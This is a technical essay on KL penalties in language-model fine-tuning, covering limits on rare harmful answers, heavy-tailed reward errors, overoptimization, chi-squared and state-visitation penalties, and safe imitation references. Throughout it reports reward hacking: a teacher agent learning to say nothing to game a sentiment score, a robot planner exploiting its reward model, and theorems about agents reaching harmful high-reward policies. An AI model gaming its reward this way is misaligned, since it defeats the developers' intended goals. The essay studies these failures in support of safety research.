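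Marks and colleagues themselves call the view that fine-tuning is conditioning "somewhat too strong". They had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, complete a message in which a user was flipping a coin to choose between a task the model tends to prefer and a harmful one. The model wrote the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time, while the pretrained model usually gave the two results about equal probability. New evidence about the assistant's character should not change a prediction about a fair coin. They suggest that the assistant's traits may also affect other text, which pure conditioning would not cause.

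### What the worst-case reading predicts

The worst-case reading implies nothing about the spread of bad behaviour to unrelated prompts, because its adversary alters the rewards for answers to training prompts, and J contains no rewards for unrelated ones. If a developer extended the KL penalty to unrelated prompts and set their reward to zero, the best model would answer them exactly as the reference model does, because any change would lower the guaranteed reward. The Bayesian reading gives the same result, since a posterior without new evidence equals the prior.

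Kaczér and colleagues tested a related method that adds a KL term, measured on the training data, to supervised training. It largely prevented broad misalignment, but it also kept models from learning the narrow harmful behaviour and hindered them on a harmless arithmetic task that required unfamiliar answers. The trust-region view explains this pattern most simply, since a model that moves less learns less of everything. The protection also appears fragile. Kaczér and colleagues cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues that misalignment spreads after a small amount of further training without the penalty.

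A worst-case approach would be more useful in the case of the helpful AI and the pretender. A cautious developer could let an adversary choose any character that fits the observed rewards, then judge the model by how that character would behave in other situations. The adversary implicit in the KL penalty cannot do this because it changes only the rewards, not the characters.

The penalty does little to prevent a change of character. The reference model gives every answer at least 5% of the probability that B gives it, so a model that always wrote as B would have a divergence of at most log 20, or about 3 nats, on any prompt. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 10 nats in their sentiment task. A limit of 10 nats would allow a complete switch to B, even if the developer measured the divergence on every prompt the model would receive.

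## What the penalty guarantees when the reward is wrong

Many developers keep the KL penalty as a safety measure, hoping that a model close to a well-behaved reference will behave well even if the reward is faulty. If the reference model almost never gives a dangerous answer, we can bound how much likelier an answer can become, how likely a bad event can become, and how far the proxy reward can overstate the true reward.

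### How much likelier an answer can become

Let R be the range of the reward, meaning its highest value minus its lowest. Training to the exact optimum multiplies the probability of answer y by exp(r(y)/β)/Z. Z is the reference model's average of exp(r/β), so it is at least exp(r_min/β), where r_min is the lowest reward. Therefore

π*(y) / π0(y) ≤ exp(R/β).

The same limit holds for any group of answers, such as all those that would help someone build a weapon, however wrong the reward is. With a reward between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is a factor of about 22,000. A dangerous answer that the reference model gives once in a million attempts could then appear at most 2.2% of the time. At β = 0.05 the limit is about 485 million, which is too high to constrain that answer at all. Some developers set β as low as 0.001.

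Jensen's inequality gives a slightly tighter limit, exp((r_max − E_π0[r])/β), which a developer can estimate by sampling from the reference model. In the three-answer example at β = 1, this limit is 14.6, compared with 20.1 for the limit based on the reward range, and answer C becomes 11.9 times as likely. Both limits follow from the formula for π* and require neither the Bayesian nor the worst-case reading. They apply only to π*, which many training runs do not reach.

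A quantilizer, which Taylor proposed in 2016, ranks the reference model's answers by reward and samples from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. No answer becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference model. If answers have hidden harm that is never negative, the quantilizer's average harm is therefore at most 1/q times the reference model's. Among all models that respect the same limit on probabilities, the quantilizer also has the highest average proxy reward, because it raises the probability of the best-scoring answers as far as the limit allows.

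In the three-answer example, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 gives C 10% of the time and B 90%, for an average proxy reward of 1.2. π* reaches the same average at β ≈ 0.735, where it gives C 24% of the time, but its KL divergence is only 0.75 nats, compared with 1.25 for the quantilizer. The KL penalty is therefore an inefficient way to keep rare answers rare. It penalizes the average log ratio, and one answer with a very large ratio adds little to that average.

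### How likely a bad event can become

A developer who knows only the divergence can still bound the probability of a bad event. Sort the answers into two groups, bad and acceptable. Merging answers into groups never increases a KL divergence. So if bad answers have probability p0 under the reference model and p under the tuned model, and the divergence is at most K, then

p log(p/p0) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − p0)] ≤ K.

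Solving for the largest possible p gives these limits:

| KL divergence, nats | Event of one in a thousand | Event of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 22% | 9.5% |
| 3 | 53% | 26% |
| 10 | 100% | 76% |

These limits hold for every model, including one from an unfinished training run. They are also exact, since a model can reach them by mixing the reference model's bad and acceptable answers. The divergence depends on rarity only through a logarithm, so making an event a thousand times rarer reduces its limit at 1 nat by little more than half. A target of 10 nats, like the one Ziegler and colleagues used, offers very little protection against rare disasters.

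Knowing the method used to produce a model can give a much tighter bound on the probability of a rare event than knowing the model's divergence from the reference. Best-of-n sampling makes no answer more than n times as likely, since each of the n drafts has the reference model's chance of being that answer. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) starts from the known result that the divergence of best-of-n is at most log n − 1 + 1/n. With n = 8,192, that is about 8 nats. The divergence alone would allow an event with a one-in-a-million chance under the reference model to reach 63%, but best-of-n can make it at most 8,192 times as likely, which keeps it below 1%.

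Developers usually average the divergence over many prompts, so the bound limits only the average chance of a bad event over prompts of the same kind. A model with an average divergence of 0.1 nats could match the reference on 99 prompts out of 100 and diverge from it by 10 nats on the remaining one.

### How far the proxy can overstate the true reward

Let v(y) be the true reward of an answer and X(y) = r(y) − v(y) the proxy's error. Putting X into the Gibbs variational identity gives, for every model π,

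E_π[X] ≤ β KL(π, π0) + β log E_π0[exp(X/β)].

The proxy therefore overstates the model's true reward by at most the penalty plus a term that depends on the proxy's errors on the reference model's answers. When that term is zero or negative, the error lies in the robust set of Brekelmans and colleagues, and the bound reduces to their guarantee. The inequality concerns averages and does not assume an adversary. The worst-case reading adds a reason to choose π*, which has the highest guaranteed reward if the developer knows only the exponential average of the errors.

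Any positive number can replace β in the bound, so after training a developer can pick the value that makes the bound tightest. If the errors are Gaussian under the reference model, with mean zero and standard deviation s, the tightest bound is s√(2K), where K is the divergence. This has the same form as Mroueh's limit on reward gains.

Training can still be guaranteed to improve the true reward. Suppose the proxy rewards are also Gaussian, with standard deviation S. The optimum then raises the average proxy reward by S²/β at a divergence of S²/(2β²). Error can account for at most sS/β of that gain, so the true reward rises by at least S(S − s)/β, which is positive at every β if the errors vary less than the proxy scores.

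The bound is useless for heavy-tailed errors because its right-hand side is infinite however strong the penalty is. Errors are heavy-tailed when exp(tx) P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every positive t. The average of exp(X/β) is at least exp(x/β) P(X > x) for every x, so taking t = 1/β shows that the average is infinite for every β. If the tail falls exactly like exp(−x/b), the bound is finite only when β is larger than b.

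### Catastrophic Goodhart

*Catastrophic Goodhart*, by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, proves that the danger is real. An infinite bound alone does not prove this, because the inequality might just be weak. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Theorem 1 of "Catastrophic Goodhart" shows that for any heavy-tailed distribution, there is another with an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the first. The new distribution raises the probability of exceeding a large threshold t to c/t, where c can be any positive number. This added probability falls on values above t, so the mean rises by about c or more. The divergence is at most about (c/t) log[1/P(X > t)]. For a heavy tail, the logarithm divided by t goes to zero as t increases, so the divergence does too.

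Suppose, for instance, that P(X > t) = 1/t³ and c = 10. At t = 1,000, raising the probability of exceeding the threshold from one in a billion to 1% takes about 0.15 nats. At t = 100,000, the same gain in the mean takes only 0.0024 nats. If the tail fell as exp(−t), that gain would take about 10 nats at either threshold.

Under Theorem 2, if a distribution is light-tailed, a limited divergence allows only a limited gain, and the gain approaches zero as the divergence does. Theorem 3 extends the heavy-tailed result to language models, relying on the facts that adding a token has a predictable effect and that the reward depends only on the finished text. Together, the theorems imply that if the true reward is light-tailed and the errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, some models have an enormous proxy reward, almost no divergence, and a true reward no better than the reference model's.

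By Theorem 4, if the error and the true reward are both light-tailed and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward under π* grows without limit as β shrinks to zero. The error must also be independent of the true reward, a condition that Kwa and colleagues give in their discussion but omit from the theorem's statement. Independence matters because the tilt factor exp((v + X)/β) is the product of exp(v/β) and exp(X/β). Under independence, the second factor leaves the distribution of v unchanged, so training selects for true reward as if there were no error.

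If the proxy's errors depend on the true reward, optimizing the proxy can fail even when those errors have light tails. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the proxy is right on average at every level of true reward, but its errors are large for middling answers and zero for all others. Very high proxy scores then come almost entirely from middling answers, so selecting for those scores stops raising the true reward.

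Their results extend beyond KL divergence. They also study selecting answers whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the errors are independent and have a much heavier tail than the true reward, the average true reward approaches the reference model's as the threshold rises. A very selective quantilizer would then gain nothing, though its 1/q limit on hidden costs would still hold.

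Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models for heavy tails: Starling 7B-alpha and a model based on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. A model that used the best sequence they found 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 points of reward for 13 nats of divergence, far less than in the heavy-tailed case.

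This is moderately good evidence that these two models do not have the problem, but it isn't proof. Light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors, and no search can cover the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. Kwa and colleagues also note that training may not find the dangerous models, since they are only one family of high scorers. A bounded or light-tailed reward rules out the problem, they add, but clipping a reward to bound it can introduce a new error. For example, a trading agent with clipped profits would receive the same reward for every loss beyond the clipping point, however large.

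Bounding the reward rules out the infinite result but not the finite danger in the toy model of Dandapanthula and colleagues. If ordinary answers score 0.8 and a harmful one-in-a-million answer scores 1, their threshold for β is about 0.0145. Below that threshold, the harmful answer gets more than half the probability under π*.

### Overoptimization in practice

Reward overoptimization is a milder and much better documented failure. In the classic study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained proxy reward models on a gold model's labels and optimized against the proxies by reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. As the divergence K grew, the gold score first rose roughly with √K and then fell. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the gold score with d(a − b log d), where d = √K and the constants a and b depend on factors such as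 the sizes of the proxy and its training set.

The same curve appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted it to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. Correcting for answer length did not solve overoptimization and may have made it worse.

These falls in gold score appear to conflict with Theorem 4, since the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested had light tails. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on the true reward, because an answer that exploits the proxy may have features that people dislike. This is plausible, and it would mean that the independence condition fails in the cases that matter most. They also acknowledge that the reward models in the original study may have had heavy-tailed errors.

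*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) analyzes how much divergence a given amount of human data can support. It models true rewards as independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation σ. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and the best of 2M draws is at most about σ√(2 log 2M) above average. A divergence of K nats separately limits the gain to σ√(2K), so the achievable gain grows as the square root of log M or K, whichever is smaller. The divergence worth allowing therefore grows only with log M, and ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats.

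Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score under best-of-n sampling followed √(log M) closely. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) and log M fitted too similarly to tell apart (R² of 0.992 and 0.990), and both fitted better than √M (0.803) and M (0.571). For the larger proxies, √(log M) fitted significantly better than log M. Reweighting the reference model's answers by exp(r/β) gave similar results. They did not train a language model against the proxies or collect human labels.

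Aminian and colleagues studied a version of best-of-n that picks among the n answers at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(r/β), instead of always taking the top one. This less aggressive selection reduced overoptimization, especially with a poor proxy. Overoptimization has persisted across newer reward models and several optimization methods. A KL penalty can slow it, but the developer can't tell from the penalty where the gold score peaks.

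### Chi-squared penalties

A different divergence gives a bound that heavy tails need not break. The chi-squared divergence is the reference model's average squared departure of the probability ratio from one:

χ²(π, π0) = E_π0[(π/π0 − 1)²].

The growth in average error from π0 to π is the reference model's average of (π/π0 − 1) times X − E_π0[X]. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds such an average by the product of the two spreads, so

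E_π[X] − E_π0[X] ≤ sd(X) √χ²(π, π0),

where sd(X) is the standard deviation of the error over the reference model's answers. This needs only a finite variance, which many heavy-tailed distributions have. The coefficient C in the earlier bound by Tang and colleagues is √(1 + χ²). In their derivation, the KL penalty cancels out of the reward-shift error, because the true and proxy objectives contain the same penalty.

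*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) proposes adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. With both penalties, an answer's probability can grow by a factor of at most 1 + R/β, up to a constant, compared with exp(R/β) with the KL penalty alone. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the bound is roughly 11 instead of 22,000.

They illustrate the difference with a prompt that has a safe answer, worth 0.5, which the reference model gives half the time. Two rare answers, one worth 1 and the other 0, each have probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of human comparisons. All remaining answers are worth 0. With 1,000 comparisons, there is about a 14% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data, and the fitted reward may then confuse them.

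If it does, KL-regularized training at β = 0.05 gives the worthless rare answer 96% of the time. The combined penalty at the same β gives it 0.5% of the time and the safe answer 99%. A larger β helps under KL alone, but even the best setting loses about 0.03 of true reward compared with always giving the safe answer, while the combined penalty at β = 0.05 loses 0.003. Huang and colleagues prove that their method does nearly as well as any model whose answers the data cover adequately, but the guarantee does not extend to good answers that the data missed.

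Bakshi and Bose (2026) prove in *Goodhart in the Planner* that the Cauchy–Schwarz bound is exact if a developer knows nothing about the error except its standard deviation. The model with the best worst case then has probabilities proportional to π0(y) max(0, r(y) − c), for some cutoff c, which is the optimum under a chi-squared penalty. They also prove that no model is guaranteed to be an improvement once the error varies as much as the proxy scores do.

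In the three-answer example, if C's true reward is −1 instead of 3, the error has a standard deviation of 0.40. For π* at β = 1, the bound guarantees an improvement of 0.03 over the reference model, and no other β guarantees more than about 0.05. The best chi-squared model never gives A, gives B 88% of the time and C 12%, and has a guaranteed improvement of 0.22. So a developer who takes the worst-case reading seriously and knows the variance of the errors has a reason to abandon the KL penalty.

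That knowledge is hard to get for rare errors. Someone who checks 10,000 of the reference model's answers has a 99% chance of missing a one-in-a-million answer. If they miss it and all the other scores are accurate, the estimated error is zero and the bound seems to permit any amount of training.

### Penalties on visited states

When an agent acts over many steps, the penalty on each action can stay small while the consequences add up. A divergence of 0.01 nats per step totals 10 nats after 1,000 steps, which is enough to make a one-in-a-million outcome 76% likely.

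*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a simulated insulin controller. The proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, so the trained controller gives slightly less than the reference controller at each step. The individual doses are similar, but the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw et al. therefore penalize the divergence between occupancy measures, which record how often a controller visits each state and takes each action there.

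Their guarantee assumes that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation ρ over the reference controller's behaviour. With each gain measured in standard deviations of the reward concerned, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)],

where χ² compares the two occupancy measures. They also prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can give a guarantee of this kind. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two kinds of penalty coincide.

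The table gives the median true reward in five environments, with the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better. "Chatbot" refers to RLHF with a larger reward model as the true reward.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
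| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | n/a | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | n/a | 9.17 |

In glucose control, penalizing visited states made a large difference, while penalizing actions failed to improve on the reference. For the chatbot, the advantage of chi-squared over KL was small compared with the variation between runs. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best penalty strengths using the true reward, which a developer could not do.

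Laidlaw and colleagues' method still trains on one proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, explicitly solve for the worst case over every reward with the assumed correlation with the proxy. The resulting penalty is based on χ² minus the square of the standardized proxy gain, so it does not penalize the part of the departure from the reference policy that the proxy gain already accounts for. Their agents had better worst-case returns than those of Laidlaw and colleagues. Neither method limits how bad the true reward can be in states that the reference policy never visits.

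### A planner that exploits its reward model

Bakshi and Bose also tested these ideas on simulated robots. At each step, their planner takes the plan proposed by a policy cloned from demonstrations and generates 256 noisy variations of it. It scores them with a learned reward model, weights them by exp(score/β), and carries out the first action of the weighted average. These are the weights of a tilted distribution with the noisy plans as the reference, and a smaller β puts more of the weight on the highest-scoring plans.

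In a drawer-opening task, the cloned policy succeeded in all 10 runs, with an average return of 898. With a reward model trained on 300 human comparisons, the planner failed in all 20 runs at β = 0.01, and its return was 216, which is 76% lower. Yet that reward model had agreed with 97% of the human judgements held back for testing. The person could not rank 55 of the 300 pairs, and experiments with the true rankings suggested that the planner needed the order of such close pairs.

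Ordinary accuracy tests gave little warning in other cases too. A drawer model trained on 500 synthetic comparisons had a test accuracy of 88%, but its scores correlated at only 0.07 with the true returns of the plans the planner was choosing among. On a window-opening task, however, harder search helped with every amount of training data.

Changing to chi-squared weights did not raise the return on the drawer task, which was 480 with the 500-comparison model, against 504 for exponential weights. At the same distance from the reference, the two kinds of weight gave similar true returns, so chi-squared weights helped mainly by moving the planner less. Setting the search strength from a measurement of the reward model's error worked better. Bakshi and Bose ranked 100 pairs of the planner's proposals by true return and set the strength according to how well the reward model agreed with that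 ranking. The planner then succeeded in every run on the drawer task and on a plate-sliding task, and kept 86–94% of the cloned policy's return on average. With the reward model trained on human labels, this method turned the search off.

This supports the theory's main recommendation, to measure errors on the distribution that training will reweight. But the measurement used true returns, which a developer would not have. When the person who had labelled the training data ranked the 100 pairs instead, the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. With a correction for tied judgements, it opened in all 10. The networks were small and the human labels came from two people, so the numbers may not carry over to language models.

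### What a correct likelihood would add

A Bayesian can make stronger claims if the evidence is a real event with a known likelihood. Suppose an answer has passed a check. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of a bad answer by the chance that the check passes it, divided by the overall pass rate, q. The chance of passing is at most one, so no answer becomes more than 1/q times as likely. This is the quantilizer's bound, and a good check improves on it. If 20% of all answers pass but only 10% of dangerous ones do, the probability of a dangerous answer falls from one in a million to one in two million.

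For a graded reward, the corresponding claim is that if the proxy is the developer's posterior mean of the true reward given the comparisons, any model chosen from those comparisons has an average true reward equal to its average proxy reward, however far it has moved from the reference. Aouad and colleagues use this claim in one of their proofs. Heavy-tailed errors need not cause a catastrophe either. If the developer knows that errors have much heavier tails than true rewards, the posterior mean discounts extreme scores because they are more likely to come from errors than from superb answers.

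This claim holds on average over the developer's uncertainty, so the proxy can still be badly wrong in a particular case. It also requires the right prior over true rewards and the right model of human judgement. Gao and colleagues observed falls in gold score, which suggest that ordinary reward models do not meet these requirements. Where the claim holds, the protection comes entirely from the reward estimate, so a developer who cared only about average true reward could set β to zero.

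## Whether the reference model deserves the trust placed in it

The bounds on bad events in fine-tuned models are useful only if the reference model rarely causes such events. But a pretrained language model imitates the people whose text it learned from, and a developer may be sure that none of those people would sabotage a power grid without knowing whether the imitation would. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that even an ideal imitation can be an unsafe reference for a capable reward-seeking agent.

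### Close to the imitation, far from the people

Let τ be the trusted policy, meaning the probabilities with which the trusted people would act. Pretraining makes KL(τ, π0) small, and the fine-tuning penalty keeps KL(π, π0) small. The developer would also like KL(π, τ) to be small, but this does not follow, because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality.

Cohen and colleagues prove this with a coin example. Suppose the trusted coin never lands heads and the reference coin lands heads 1% of the time. KL(τ, π0) is then log(1/0.99), about 0.01 nats. If the fine-tuned coin is identical to the reference coin, KL(π, π0) is zero, but KL(π, τ) is infinite because the fine-tuned coin sometimes lands heads and the trusted coin never does.

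The error matters more when fine-tuning rewards heads. A coin that always lands heads has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the reference coin but an infinite divergence from the trusted one. So an error that adds 0.01 nats to the imitator's training loss can reduce an infinite fine-tuning penalty to a finite one.

### Simple behaviour in new situations

More data should shrink the reference model's errors in familiar situations, but errors in new situations are harder to reduce. A Bayesian imitator keeps many models of its demonstrators, weights each by its prior probability and its fit to the data, and predicts with the weighted average. Suppose one model predicts that people will go on as before, and another makes the same predictions until the first power cut, then predicts that people will repeat a single word forever. Data from before the first power cut fit both models equally well,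 so their relative weights stay the same as in the prior.

Cohen and colleagues make this precise with Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of Bayesian prediction that no computer can carry out exactly. It gives every computable predictor a prior weight of 2^−n, where n is the length of the predictor's program in bits. The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it.

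Their Theorem 1 concerns an agent with a utility function U, which scores its whole history between 0 and 1. Let E be an event that has just happened for the first time, h the record so far, and v any value below the best the agent could still achieve, judged by the imitator's own forecasts of the world. Then some policy achieves more than v while its total divergence from the imitator, from that moment on, is at most Δ log 2 nats, where

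Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v π0(h)) + d.

Here π0(h) is the probability the imitator gave to the record, and d is a constant for the code that runs the search. (The bound in the theorem's statement is about twice as large, but the proof gives this one.)

The proof pairs every model in the imitator's class with a modified copy. The copy makes the same predictions until E happens, then searches for a policy worth more than v and follows it. The extra code takes at most Δ bits, so the copy's prior weight is at least 2^−Δ times the original's. Since E has never happened before, both have predicted the past data equally well, so this ratio holds however much data there is. Together the copies have at least 2^−Δ of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives every sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the high-value policy gives it, so the log of the policy's probability divided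 by the imitator's is at most Δ log 2.

How worrying this is depends on the size of Δ. Cohen and colleagues call d small but give no figure. If Δ were 1,000 bits, the divergence could be as high as 693 nats, far more than developers allow for a single answer. But the theorem covers an agent's whole lifetime. At 0.4 nats per token, as in the early GPT-2 sentiment task, an agent would use up 693 nats in about 1,700 tokens. It could also imitate people perfectly until E happened, then use its whole allowance. So the result matters more for long-running agents than for chatbots that start afresh with each question. The theorem also concerns only reward, and the conclusion that the agent would be dangerous depends on a separate premise, that near-maximal scores on a faulty utility function require harmful behaviour.

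Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities two policies give to the same event. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on this distance, only actions that maximize the agent's expected utility gain probability, even if the reference is the trusted policy. They therefore do not blame the KL divergence itself.

### Why more data helps so slowly

The amount of training data affects the bound only through K(E). A long record already contains the simplest events, so the next new one takes more bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing the simplest new event in your second month of life with the simplest new event of last month. They prove that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, even the logarithm of the logarithm of the record's length.

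The proof uses the event "the record has reached length T", which is always new when it happens and is about as complex as the number T. Some enormous numbers, such as 10^100, have very short descriptions, so there is always a simple new event somewhere ahead. However, it may be far beyond the agent's lifetime, and the proof doesn't show how soon an opportunity would come. Cohen and colleagues cite self-driving cars as practical support, since they keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

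The argument also depends on real networks sharing the idealized imitator's preference for short programs. Cohen and colleagues cite Ilya Sutskever's view that neural networks generalize well because they approximate this preference, and they looked for signs of it in a language model.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model then close to the state of the art, wrote a student's side of a conversation. The agent, a small network that adjusted Mixtral's token probabilities, wrote the teacher's side. The agent's reward was a score from 0 to 1 for how positive each student reply sounded, according to a separate sentiment classifier. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

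The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per token but could not tune it. Either the agent found a strategy so rewarding that the penalty hardly mattered, or the penalty stopped it from learning at all. So they gave the agent a KL budget for the whole conversation and designed the network to stay within it. They ran three experiments with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat experiments because its agent earned much less reward.

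With 20 nats of KL divergence, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and the classifier scored its empty replies as neutral, at 0.5. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. After that, Mixtral also predicted silence, so staying silent added little more. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it was moderately successful at producing silence. As judge, GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the original Mixtral's teacher to the 10-nat agent in 84.7% of comparisons and to the 20-nat agent in 88.7%.

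Cohen and colleagues then trained the agents on conversations of 512 tokens with the same budgets. The divergence per token halved, but empty replies were about as frequent as before with the 10-nat budget and more frequent with the 20-nat budget. They conclude that developers should watch the total divergence instead of the average per token.

That conclusion is well supported, but the experiment does not show that imitation error caused the silence. A budget of 20 nats is enough for an agent to always do something that the reference model does once in 485 million conversations, so an agent regularized towards real teachers might have fallen silent too. To rule this out, Cohen and colleagues guess that real teachers keep saying nothing to remarks like the student's in fewer than one in 22,000 conversations. If so, the agent is within 10 nats of Mixtral but more than 10 nats from human behaviour.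 The guess is reasonable, but they did not measure the frequency.

The researchers acknowledge that the experiment also leaves part of the theorem untested. In the theorem, a high-reward policy is simple because a short program can search for it, whereas silence is simple for other reasons. In the experiment, the agent did not wait for an unprecedented event, and the result was bad teaching rather than a catastrophe.

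### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose using the lowest of the models' predictions instead of their average. The idea comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). The imitator in that paper ranks its models of the demonstrator by posterior weight and keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any kept model assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to act.

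Suppose two kept models give three actions probabilities of (0.70, 0.28, 0.02) and (0.60, 0.40, 0). The imitator uses the lower probability for each action, which gives 0.60, 0.28 and 0, and asks for help the remaining 12% of the time. An ordinary Bayesian average would give the third action some probability.

If the true demonstrator is among the kept models, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would. A policy's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator, so limiting the first also limits the second. The same inference fails for the coins. The true demonstrator stays among the kept models with probability at least 1 − δ if α is less than δ times its prior weight.

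However, the imitator's requests take up the demonstrator's time. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the cubes of the imitator's probabilities of asking have a finite expected sum, so requests become rarer but may never stop. For example, if the probability at step t were 1/√t, the cubes would have a finite sum, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps. The bound on the sum is also very loose. With two possible actions, a true model with a prior weight of 1%, and α = 0.0001, it is about 5 × 10^15.

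A toy simulation went much better. An imitator with about half a million candidate models learned to choose restaurants for a travel agency's three clients, who would leave if the choices stopped matching their tastes. Over 32,768 steps, roughly 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, it asked for help about 487 times. No client left in any of 20 runs. But the true demonstrator was one of the candidates, which is hard to arrange when the demonstrator is a real person.

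Cohen and colleagues also don't know a practical way to build such an imitator from a language model. An ensemble might approximate one, but where a catastrophe is possible, they would want a strong argument that the ensemble covers every plausible demonstrator.

In related work, the agent can pursue reward as well as imitate. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), which inspired the imitator, describes a pessimistic agent that performs at least as well as its mentor while asking for help less and less, and argues informally that it would surpass some mentors. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent's requests for help and its regret can both grow more slowly than time, even when some mistakes are irreversible. This agent must transfer knowledge between similar states, so unprecedented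 events remain the hard case.

### How much information a safe reward needs

A developer who cannot trust the reference model might try to specify the reward more carefully. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, estimate how much information that would take. Their agent knows its environment and maximizes a proxy reward that depends only on outcomes. For its average true reward to reach a safety threshold V, the proxy must contain at least

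(1/p) × KL(V, ε)

bits of information about the true reward. The KL divergence here, in bits, is between two coins that land heads with probabilities V and ε. The number ε is small when maximizing an unrelated reward almost always leads to a true reward near zero. The number p is the best chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent has of bringing about any one particular outcome.

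Marklund and colleagues interpret the KL factor as growing with the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome. The factor 1/p is roughly the number of safe outcomes the agent needs to list, since most will turn out to be unattainable. With V = 0.5 and both ε and p equal to one in a million, the bound is about 9 million bits, or 1.1 megabytes.

Their own example, a coding agent that maintains a company's software, is far larger. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. But it takes terabytes only to describe a particular outcome in full. If one outcome in a million is safe, about 20 bits are enough to pick out a safe one.

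The bound also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about whether the next one is. A second theorem lets outcomes in the same group share a reward, but rewards are still independent across groups. Human preferences have much more structure than this, so the terabyte figures probably overstate the information a developer must supply.

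In the same model, a KL penalty can help. However little information the proxy is allowed to contain, some proxy and some penalty strength give a higher true reward than the starting point, provided that the starting policies are not all equally good. But the theorem's reference is a set of policies that contain no information about the environment, much like an untrained network, and are harmless because they are incompetent. A pretrained language model has learned a great deal about the world, including how people deceive one another, so the theorem does not justify trusting it as a reference.

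### A better prior, several priors, or a second adversary

On the Bayesian reading, even an ideal imitator of people can be a bad prior and so produce a bad posterior. The imitator is right to give an unseen behaviour a small probability, because it is unsure what people would do. But if that uncertainty about people is reused as a prior over good answers, a high reward counts as evidence for the strange behaviour. Suppose an exploit has a probability of one in a million and earns 0.5 more reward than ordinary behaviour. Under π*, it becomes as likely as ordinary behaviour at β ≈ 0.036. If it earns an extra 0.5 on each of 100 replies in one long episode, this happens at β ≈ 3.6, because the penalty for switching applies once while the gains add up.

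A better prior would have to give such exploits almost no probability in situations the data don't cover. The developer would therefore need to know in advance what to exclude. Testing offers limited reassurance because even a large sample can miss a rare exploit, and the results apply only to situations like those tested.

Another response is to hedge over several reference models. The usual Bayesian method is to average them, which keeps any behaviour that at least one of them allows. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) instead penalizes a weighted sum of the divergences from each model. The exact optimum is again a tilted distribution, but its reference is proportional to the weighted geometric mean of the models, so an answer has zero probability if any one model gives it zero probability. Language models do not give probabilities of exactly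 zero, however, so a low probability from one model lowers the geometric mean without making it zero. If nine of ten equally weighted models give an answer a probability of 1% and the tenth gives it one in ten billion, the geometric mean is still about 0.16% before rescaling.

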